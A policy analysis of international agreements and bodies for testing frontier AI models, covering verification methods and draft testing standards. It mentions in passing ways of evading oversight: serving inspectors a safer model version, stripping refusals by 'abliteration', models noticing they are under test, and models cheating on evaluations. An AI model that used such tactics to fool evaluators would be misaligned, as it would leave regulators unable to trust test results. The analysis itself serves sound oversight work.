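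The strongest sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The commitment covers the whole life of a model, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Its reliance on national authorities limits what it adds, because developers must usually obey a demanding standard anyway if an authority has set one, and have nothing to comply with otherwise. The phrase "or recognized" is more promising, because it would let a small country adopt another's standard instead of writing its own.

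Developers' duties have more qualifiers. A developer commits to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, though the declaration doesn't specify to whom. It must also support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves only the developer to decide what is appropriate.

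Anthropic's refusal in September to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release shows how little this passage requires. If the declaration had been in force, and Anthropic and the UK had both signed it, the refusal would probably not have breached it. Anthropic could have replied that British testing is voluntary under existing arrangements, or that another qualified evaluator had seen the model. A company that currently shares nothing could say it was following its existing practice.

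Such caution is understandable, since a developer may doubt an evaluator's security or face legal limits on sharing a model abroad. Few companies would agree unconditionally to admit any qualified tester. But a narrower exception would have met these concerns. For example, the text could have required a developer that refuses access to publish its reasons.

The promise on shutdowns is firmer. Developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, even while a model is in training or in use only inside the company. The explicit mention of internal use is an advance on the September Call. But under the declaration, each developer decides when to use these mechanisms, and they can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

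The text is weak on open-weight models. Developers only acknowledge the benefits of open-weight development and the risk from people who remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish the weights of some of their models, and Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, could sign the text without changing their practices.

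Governments made few firm promises of their own. They committed to offering secure channels for whistleblowers, including employees who fear retaliation, which would fill one of the gaps the British parliamentary committee identified in November. They also recognised the need for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories committed to sharing information about incidents and giving early warning, but the only specific steps are aligning how they classify incidents and exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

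### The missing risk limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objected that the declaration is too weak. The signatories haven't agreed how capable or how poorly controlled a model may be before a developer must hold it back. In this respect the declaration is weaker than one of the texts it builds on, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Companies including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) promised in those commitments to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the commitments didn't set shared limits either.

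When Macron announced the declaration, he said it made progress towards better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. LawZero and SaferAI, which also work on AI safety, signed it, so not every group in the field shares CeSIA's objection. A defender could add that measurement has to come before limits, because a limit such as "two completed attacks in ten" would mean different things in London and Tokyo as long as institutes test under different conditions.

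This argument supports doing things in that order, but it doesn't justify leaving out a deadline for agreeing on limits. Without limits, governments could use the common framework to produce comparable reports on a dangerous model and still not decide what to do about it. Governments could agree now that no developer should release a model that copies itself to outside computers without permission, and improve the tests for that behaviour later.

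More than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA helped to organise, at the UN in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026, covering both uses and behaviours of AI, with strong means of enforcement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that replicate themselves. With less than a month left, no such agreement is in sight. The closest governments have come is the September Call's "capability thresholds", which nobody has defined.

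### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told reporters in September that he would use the UK's G20 presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. He argued that AISI's expertise and Britain's relations with the EU, the US and China could make the country an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The UK then signed the Paris declaration, and on 12 November it agreed with Norway, one of the two initiators of the September Call, to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

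Burnham gave the plan a name and some detail before the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises his proposal. He warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. He then called for international agreement on four "guardrails".

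One proposed guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Another is that developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. A further guardrail would let independent experts check that developers are managing those risks. The last concerns public confidence that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

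These guardrails differ greatly in how easily anyone could enforce them. The duty to disclose risks and report incidents resembles existing law in California and the EU, and diplomats could easily turn it into a treaty article. No developer can yet guarantee the outcome described in the first guardrail, because alignment tests can find misbehaviour but cannot prove its absence. Governments also can't require a company to have the public's confidence.

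Only the guardrail on independent experts deals directly with testing, and its wording does not require them to run the model. They could check that a developer is managing its risks by reading its policies and interviewing its staff. The proposal also does not require the check to happen before release, give the experts a right of access, or specify what they can do if they disagree with the company. Burnham's "line in the sand" is the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, but testers could use it only if it were defined as a measurement.

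The Compact does not yet have a text for governments to sign. Burnham has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders' meeting, which the United States is due to host in Miami in mid-December. The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 but has set no date for adopting the Compact. AISI's document matters more than the four guardrails because it could supply the methods that all three texts leave out.

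Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries. At home, he has only asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that he promised to pass covers the security of essential services and data centres, and the announcement proposes no power to obtain a model. Britain will therefore be asking other governments to agree that independent experts can check developers while AISI still needs those developers' permission.

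### A failed test under the three texts

Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical model introduced earlier, completes the simulated network attack in four of ten attempts two weeks before its launch. Suppose also that every relevant party has signed all three texts, and that most outside experts think four successes are too many.

Under the September Call, the developer has met its obligations by testing Larch and giving qualified evaluators access, so it can launch on schedule. If the proposed institution existed and had set a threshold that Larch exceeds, its member states would meet to discuss the model. Under the Paris declaration, the developer must disclose what Larch can do, but it and the evaluators may withhold the details if they consider them too sensitive to publish. Whether anyone can stop the launch depends on national law, as it would have without the declaration. The Compact's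 principle that people should be able to step in comes closest to addressing the problem, but it doesn't specify who those people are.

| | September Call | Paris declaration | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must test?** | Companies, with independent evaluators given sufficient access | Independent evaluators, whom developers support "where appropriate" | Undecided; independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
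| **Who judges the result?** | Nobody named; an international institution might later set standards | National authorities, where they have set or recognised a standard | Undecided |
| **What follows from a failure?** | Possibly a meeting of states, if the institution is created | Nothing specified; developers must be able to shut a model down, but decide when | Someone can "step in"; who and how are undecided |
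| **Who has joined?** | 20 countries and the Commission at launch, 26 countries by 25 September | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Nobody yet |

### The United States and China

Two days after the September Call, the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security. France, which chaired the meeting, invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems for states to assess frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

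The governments disagreed more. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the French foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, answered that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the American position as a rejection of international controls.

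Kratsios had been blunter at the Council a year earlier, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies and argued that progress depended on national independence and sovereignty rather than bureaucratic management. Washington accepts testing, which its own agencies do, but objects to making it compulsory and to giving foreign or international bodies a say over American companies. These objections conflict with both central points of the September Call. The Paris declaration should have been easier to accept, since it leaves standards to national authorities and lets developers decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. The United States sent its Treasury secretary but still didn't sign, which suggests that softer wording alone will not win its support.

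China's public position is almost the opposite. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He argued that AI governance was fragmented and that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal is mainly about sharing technology and closing the gap between rich and poor countries, but it also includes work towards common rules. Such a body might help spread testing expertise, but it would need a very different mandate to judge whether a Chinese or American model is safe to release.

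China supports global governance but did not sign the Call or the Paris declaration. The most likely explanation is that Beijing prefers a forum it helped design and has little to gain from joining a text other governments wrote. It is paying attention to the risks at home. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, notes that the authorities released version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks. Zhang also cites a Reuters report that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were expected to brief the Council. Xinhua's account of the meeting lists four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company.

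Russia, a permanent member of the Council, took a third position, agreeing that humans must keep control of AI but insisting that each state should decide on the controls for itself and that any dialogue should be between governments. The Paris declaration does not meet that last condition, because companies signed it alongside heads of government.

The G20 has an advantage over Helsinki, Oslo and Paris as a starting point because the United States, China and Russia are all members. Only eight of its 19 member countries appear on either the September Call's launch list or the Dutch list of Paris signatories. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each block a paragraph, and President Trump has called warnings of an existential danger from AI a "HOAX". South Africa got a leaders' declaration adopted in November 2025 while the United States boycotted its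 summit. The UK could try the same with the Compact, but a testing agreement without the United States would leave out most of the models it is meant to cover.

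## What kind of international body could set and enforce a testing standard?

The texts governments drafted in autumn 2026 don't specify who would run a common testing standard or what powers that body would have. Leaving aside a body run by the developers, there are four main designs. An international inspectorate could examine models directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examines nuclear sites. A certifying body could check that each country supervises its own developers properly, as in civil aviation. National institutes could agree to accept each other's test results. Or a UN institution could set standards and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

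To see how these bodies differ, suppose that the developer of Larch, the invented model, works in a country that belongs to whichever body exists, and plans to sell Larch as an online service in thirty countries. The common standard allows a model to complete at most two attacks in ten attempts on the simulated network, and Larch completes four.

### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

The IAEA sets standards for safeguarding nuclear material, sends inspectors to check compliance, and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency with the same three tasks for frontier AI. The agency would grow out of the national testing institutes in stages. The institutes would first run evaluations and compare their methods. Governments would then agree on shared safeguards, and the agency would start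 monitoring companies and auditing their data centres only after that.

Larch's developer would declare the model to the agency, whose inspectors would test it or supervise the test. It is less clear what would happen after the four successful attacks. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes that process as highly politicised and too slow for AI. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, both have a veto on the Council. An agency modelled on the IAEA could report that Larch had failed and still be unable to delay its release, unless the developer's home government had promised in advance to act on the agency's findings.

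The inspectors would also learn information that other countries want. A thorough test could uncover new ways of breaking into networks, and access to the weights could expose the developer's methods. The IAEA faces a similar problem with the intelligence that governments share, so it limits access to a few staff, has them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishes leaks. An AI inspectorate could go further by testing on the developer's premises and leaving with only the scores.

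Inspectors can also see only what the rules allow. The United States and Saudi Arabia have negotiated a civil nuclear deal, which US lawmakers have yet to approve. The deal would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. It leaves out the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA's head still called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). An equivalent AI agreement would give inspectors immediate access to Larch but none to a stronger, undeclared model that the developer uses internally.

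### Certifying countries, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees aviation and publishes the results, but it leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

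Trager and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Their example threshold for models is 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the EU's current figure, though they expected to adjust it over time.

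In this design, Larch's home regulator would test the model, or have a third party do so, and refuse a licence after the four successful attacks. The other countries would know only that a certified regulator had examined the model, and would never see the weights or the attack methods. This suits countries with leading developers, because foreign governments would deal with their officials rather than directly with the companies. A country too small to run its own regulator could have the international body monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them.

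The weak point is the home regulator, which may not want to hold back a national champion. When Hans Blix ran the IAEA, he compared its work to lift inspections and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. If the regulator let Larch through anyway, the international body could withdraw the country's certificate, but that would shut out every developer in the country, including the careful ones. Members would hesitate to do that to a large country over one model. The next audit might also come months after the launch.

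### Institutes that accept one another's results

Mutual recognition already exists for electrical goods. In the certification systems of the International Electrotechnical Commission, testing bodies review one another's work and countries may not repeat tests. Under a similar system for Larch, one institute, probably the home country's, would test the model and send the other countries a standard report. Only that institute would need access to the weights, and it could leave the attack methods out of the report. The developer would face one test instead of as many as thirty.

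But a network could agree on the test method and still let each country set its own limit. All thirty countries would then accept that Larch completed four attacks in ten, but twenty might set the limit at two and the other ten might set it at five, so Larch would go on sale in those ten. To keep it off the market everywhere, the countries would need a common limit as well as a common test.

The existing network, NAAIMES, has published guidance on evaluation, but its members have not agreed to accept one another's results. National laws also differ on which models they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that seventeen of the twenty define the models they regulate. Fifteen of those define them by a written description or by the kind of content they produce. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property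 of the model itself. A country whose law does not cover Larch would have little use for another country's certificate for it.

Developers might also look for the most lenient institute. Peer review would make that harder, and so would letting any member retest a random sample of approved models, though retesting would duplicate some work.

### A UN institution that convenes governments

The September Call asked UN members to explore an institution of this kind. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, later called for talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants countries to develop the framework within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to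 manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing for it. Robinson (2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which the UN would convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028, starting with immediate negotiations between the United States and China.

The September Call outlines a version in which the institution would set the limit of two attacks in ten but wouldn't necessarily test anything itself. The home country's institute would report Larch's result, and the institution would call a meeting. Larch could be on sale in all thirty countries before the diplomats met, unless the home government held it back. The Call doesn't include a standstill rule, which would make this design much stronger by keeping any model that crosses the limit off the market for, say, 30 days while governments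 decide what to do.

The governments would also need to know what Larch can do, but nearly 200 delegations could not keep an attack method secret. So a small group of security-cleared experts would have to examine the evidence, and everyone else would have to trust their summary. That would be hard to arrange, even leaving aside how to divide votes between rich and poor countries.

The table sets out what would happen to Larch, and to a developer outside the agreement.

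| | Who tests? | Who sees the weights and hazardous findings? | Who can delay release? | What if the developer is outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectorate** | International inspectors | The inspectors, perhaps only on the developer's premises | The home government; the agency can only report, unless members give it more power | Inspectors have no right of entry; members can withhold chips |
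| **Certification of countries** | The home regulator or a third party | The home regulator and any third party it uses | The home regulator, by refusing a licence | Members refuse the model, and perhaps goods made with it |
| **Network of institutes** | One member institute | That institute; the others get a report | Each country in its own market, if its law allows | The developer can volunteer for a test; otherwise each country decides |
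| **UN institution** | The home country's institute | That institute, and perhaps a small cleared group | The home government; the institution can only call a meeting | Its country is probably a UN member, but may have no law that binds the developer |

### What would make developers comply?

None of the four bodies could do much to a company by itself. Governments would have to impose the penalties, and the penalty with the widest reach is loss of customers. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. If most of the thirty countries refuse untested models, Larch's developer has a reason to submit to testing even if its own government never joins.

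Some leaders already favour this approach. President Macron told the Barbados summit that agreeing to the principles of the Paris declaration should be a condition of market access. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed it, twice as many as on the Dutch government's list two weeks earlier. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the right to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of sale.

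A ban on uncertified AI needs many countries to maintain it, but each would prefer that others be the ones to refuse a good product. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban a condition of certification, so that a country that admits uncertified AI loses access to the other members' markets. This would make breaking the ban expensive, but the arrangement could still collapse if one or two of the largest markets left.

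The bigger difficulty is that banning the best AI models would hurt a country far more than banning an unsafe foreign airline, which only means losing some flights. Its companies, hospitals and network defenders would have to do without those models while rivals elsewhere kept using them. The threat of a ban is believable only if approved models are nearly as good, or if so many large markets join that developers can't ignore them. Customers could also get around a ban by reaching an online service through a foreign account. Excluding goods made with unapproved AI looks close to impossible, because a customs officer can't tell which model wrote the software in a car.

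Trade law is less of an obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization rules, if they cover AI at all, contain exceptions for safety and national security that would probably permit such restrictions. A government would still have to avoid arbitrary discrimination and might have to show that no milder measure would work. An agreed international standard would help its case, because the rules on technical trade barriers rely heavily on such standards.

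Governments could also put conditions on access to computing power. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that follow the inspectorate's safeguards. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports. Many steps in making these chips depend on just one to three companies. Stockpiling the chips has limited use because new generations soon make them obsolete. Trager and colleagues would also forbid data centres to rent computing power to unlicensed developers. This would cover outside developers that train their models in a member country.

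Such controls would affect many countries that import their chips, but would give other governments little leverage over the United States, whose cooperation the controls require. Belfield acknowledges that they would also encourage smuggling, antagonise China and increase the incentive to build rival supply chains. They would do little to restrict a model that already exists, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

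Liability would let the victims of an attack claim compensation. Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A testing standard would strengthen the bank's case, because the bank could show that the developer had released Larch after tests found twice the permitted number of successful attacks. But a Barbadian judgment is worth little if the developer has no assets in Barbados. Small countries could therefore require developers to carry insurance or deposit money before selling a model.

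Publicity is the easiest penalty for an international body to impose. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they caution that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. A similar list of countries that allow untested models to be released would embarrass some governments. It would have more effect if insurers and large customers used it when deciding whom to deal with.

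### Showing that the tested model is the released one

A certificate is useless if customers get a different model from the one the testers saw. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with AI rules. They have done much less work on how to combine these methods so that one makes up for another's weaknesses.

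A cryptographic fingerprint is the natural starting point. A program turns the file of Larch's weights into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The tester records this fingerprint, and an inspector later compares it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. The inspector needs only the fingerprint, so the weights can stay secret.

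However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. It would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, for instance, if only their safeguards differ. A certificate would therefore also have to record the filters, the tools the model can use and its access to the internet.

Someone also has to confirm what is running on the servers, which the developer controls. The chips could do this by issuing a signed record of the software and weights they have loaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining such chips with an international body that negotiates standards, uses the chips to certify compliance, and sends auditors only when someone disputes the result. Fewer foreign inspectors would then learn a company's secrets, but rival governments would first have to trust the same chip.

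Inspectors could instead pose as ordinary customers and repeat part of the test on the public service. They would need many attempts because results vary by chance. If a model has an even chance of succeeding on each attempt, two sets of ten attempts will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so a jump from four successes to seven would prove little. Repeating long attempts is expensive. A dishonest developer could also spot the inspectors' accounts and give them a safer version, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

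Later changes are harder to handle because they are constant and mostly harmless. Belfield expected monitoring to be manageable because big advances would come only every one to two years, but new frontier models now arrive within months of each other. Retesting after every change would overwhelm the institutes, but some retesting is needed because the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did much better than the earlier one in AISI's tests. A workable rule might require a short retest after any further training, and a full one if the short test shows a clear gain or the developer gives the model powerful new tools. The developer would have to report such changes, and spot checks would help verify that it does.

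No combination of these methods will give certainty, so governments will have to decide how much doubt to accept. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence website, discusses the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed over how many inspections to allow, and their figures reflected political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspection. An AI agreement could similarly cover public releases but leave out internal use because it is harder to check.

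### When the weights are public

If Larch's developer publishes the weights, anyone can easily download the file, compute its fingerprint and check it against the certificate, but almost every other part of verification becomes harder.

A regulator cannot recall the copies of Larch, and people can strip out its safeguards or train it further without submitting the result for retesting. Market access also gives governments less leverage, because a developer that gives its model away may have no sales to lose. Governments could order hosting sites and cloud companies to remove Larch. That would make it harder to find and to run at scale, but would do little to stop someone who already has a copy and enough chips from using it.

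So the test has to come before publication and be more demanding. Testers should assume that the safeguards will fail, and measure what Larch can do without them and after further training by a skilled attacker. A standard could also require a developer to offer the model as an online service for some months before publishing the weights, so that problems would be found while the company could still shut the model down.

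Open weights let researchers and small companies study and adapt a model without anyone's permission, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. A stricter test with a clear limit is easier to defend than a ban on open weights, since it would leave most open-weight models unaffected. The test would still fail if a capable developer outside the agreement published a model that members had refused to approve. A group of large markets can achieve a good deal with online services even if some developers' home countries stay out, but it needs those countries to join to enforce a standard for open weights.

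### How well do the comparisons hold?

International nuclear inspections took years to develop, and in one respect they are a poor guide for AI. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Its first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and the template for inspection agreements followed in the early 1970s. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries that have the most powerful models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that governments today lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

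Nuclear inspectors can also compare the plutonium a country declares with the plutonium they measure, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Copying an AI model leaves no missing material for inspectors to detect. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Belfield replies that training, unlike the finished model, needs huge data centres that inspectors can see and monitor. Monitoring data centres is a good way to detect secret training as long as frontier models still need so much computing power in one place, but it doesn't help establish whether a finished model is safe to release.

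Aviation is a less encouraging precedent than it first appears. Representatives of 52 governments negotiated the treaty that created ICAO in about a month at the end of 1944. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 that year to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, though better aircraft must account for much of that. But ICAO began compulsory safety audits, the part of its system that the AI proposal borrows, only in 1999, more than half a century after the treaty. Aviation is also easier to regulate than AI, because everyone agrees on what a plane crash is and officials can detain a plane when it lands.

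The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the most discouraging comparison. They began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty, and governments have long disagreed over whether any rules should be binding. Trager and colleagues would avoid this deadlock by keeping military AI out of the agreement. That would only partly help, because a test of Larch's hacking ability measures a capability that armies and intelligence agencies want.

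### Starting with a few countries

These delays matter less if a small group of countries can begin without waiting for the rest. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, started as a project of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and took shape quickly once France and the United States backed it. Trager and colleagues recommend trying a small group alongside global talks, since its members can agree faster and are more willing to share secrets. The drawback is weaker legitimacy, because countries that had no part in writing the rules will be slower to accept them.

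The other advantage over 1953 is that national institutes already exist. AISI and its counterparts employ testers and have a network in which to compare methods, so nobody has to build an agency from nothing. This makes mutual recognition the most practical starting point. Certification could follow when more countries have laws to certify compliance with. An inspectorate could follow only if governments came to distrust one another's regulators enough to admit foreign inspectors. In the meantime, a UN institution could set common limits if its members agreed on a standstill rule.

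The EU and the UK could begin with a single agreement on cyber tests. AISI has the expertise, and the European Commission has the legal powers that AISI lacks. If the Commission accepted AISI's results as evidence under the AI Act, developers would need to take only one test and would have a strong reason to take it. AISI would still need a developer's permission to test a model before release, so either Parliament would have to give AISI a right of access, or the Commission would have to treat a refusal as grounds for its own investigation.

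## What do the written testing standards say so far?

For the Commission to accept AISI's results, or for one country to accept another's, both sides need a written test method to refer to. The network of testing institutes, the international standards bodies, their American counterparts and the developers' own association have each published one or are drafting one. These documents agree on much of how to run and record a test. But none contains a common pass mark, and the network's guidance excludes most of the tests that made Mythos Preview look dangerous.

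### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the UK and DIN for Germany, each with one vote. Companies, universities and governments supply the experts who draft the standards.

A project begins with a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and at least five must promise to provide experts. A working group writes a draft and sends it to the subcommittee for comments, sometimes repeatedly. The national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on the revised text. It passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the drafters make technical changes after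 that, there is another vote. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months for the process. Members then review the standard every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025).

ISO and IEC also publish lesser documents. A technical specification can contain requirements, but the subcommittee can approve it without the twelve-week vote. ISO intends this type for subjects where the technology is still developing. A technical report contains only information, but it can still be slow to produce. SC 42's report on AI benchmarking was already at the committee stage when ISO/IEC (2024) circulated a draft in November 2024, and it entered publication 15 months later, in February 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106*.

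Developers release frontier models much faster than standards bodies write standards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Mythos 5 in June and had Mythos 5.1 by September. At that rate, one company would release about ten models during a two-year standards project. The standard vocabulary also lags behind the technology. SC 42 published its basic AI terms in 2022, and ISO/IEC was still circulating a draft amendment to define generative AI in 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

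### Singapore's proposal

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is the SC 42 project closest to a testing standard for frontier models. It covers generative AI systems that take in text and return text. Voting on the proposal closed in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives September 2025 as the start of work. Tao (2026), in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, reported on the project in April 2026, as more than 35 national bodies prepared to discuss it in Singapore.

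In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at the first drafting stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. If the work takes two years from its start, the document, a technical specification, will appear in September 2027. Its editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

Under the proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a tester would combine benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with criteria for scoring the answers. Red-teaming is more improvised, with people or other models trying prompt after prompt to find a weakness. The proposal limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts, so it excludes techniques such as poisoning a model's training data. The standard would also include guidance on interpreting and documenting results.

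The proposal rules out specifying quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. One tester could try fifty prompts on Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, another could try fifty thousand, and both might claim to have followed the standard. China's national standard sets 1,000 questions and a 90% pass mark, which shows that a testing standard can include such numbers. They are easier to settle on when one government decides which answers are acceptable than when two-thirds of the voting countries must agree.

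The scope is also narrow for frontier models. It suits a chatbot better than an agent that moves through a computer network, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's 32-step attack.

### The network's guidance

*Best Practice* (2026) gives the most detailed instructions for testers so far. NAAIMES, a network of ten members, completed it in July as voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

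Suppose an outside firm wants to test Larch's knowledge of virology. It must first write down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. It then looks for existing benchmarks, checks that they measure that knowledge, and rejects any on which all the leading models score near the maximum. It also considers whether the questions might have been in Larch's training data, because a model can score well by reproducing answers it was trained on.

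The next step is elicitation. The firm can rewrite its prompts and adjust settings, such as how long Larch reasons before answering, but it must not do so on the questions that will produce the final score. Otherwise it may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those questions. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. With 200 questions, the firm might use four, 150 and 46. These shares are a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

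The guidance also partly resolves a conflict between comparing models and measuring the most each one can do. Testers should always score answers the same way, but they may give each model a different prompt to measure its best performance, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its ability.

The firm should ask each question several times, report the uncertainty, and state how it combined the attempts, because the method of combining them can completely change the result. If Larch gets a question right in four attempts out of ten, it scores 40% on average, passes if one success is enough, and fails if the tester uses the majority result. A buyer of Larch probably cares about the average, but one success may be enough for a cyberattack that is easy to retry.

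Finally, the firm keeps full logs, including the model version, the provider and every setting, so that others can tell which snapshot of Larch it tested. It reads a sample of the logs for signs of cheating, such as looking up the answers online. The firm also reports any output in which Larch refers to seeming to be under test, though the absence of such output does not prove that the model was unaware.

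This is sound practice, but the guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. AISI's network attack, Anthropic's virology trials and the search for jailbreaks all fall into these categories. The guidance also excludes interpreting the results. AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

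### The American drafts

The network based its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft document from CAISI, the US testing centre. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network still cited it as a draft in July. The draft covers much the same topics as the network's guidance and adds a part on analysing and reporting results. Under the draft, testers should share details of their methods and qualify their claims. In February, NIST published a separate paper on statistical models for stating the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST tried these out on 22 frontier models.

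The draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to this, citing more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had barely improved. A model that always fails the same tasks can have the same score as one that fails different tasks each time, but only the first has weaknesses that a user can plan around. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to include the worst outcomes along with the average. They also suggest using reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions, as in aviation.

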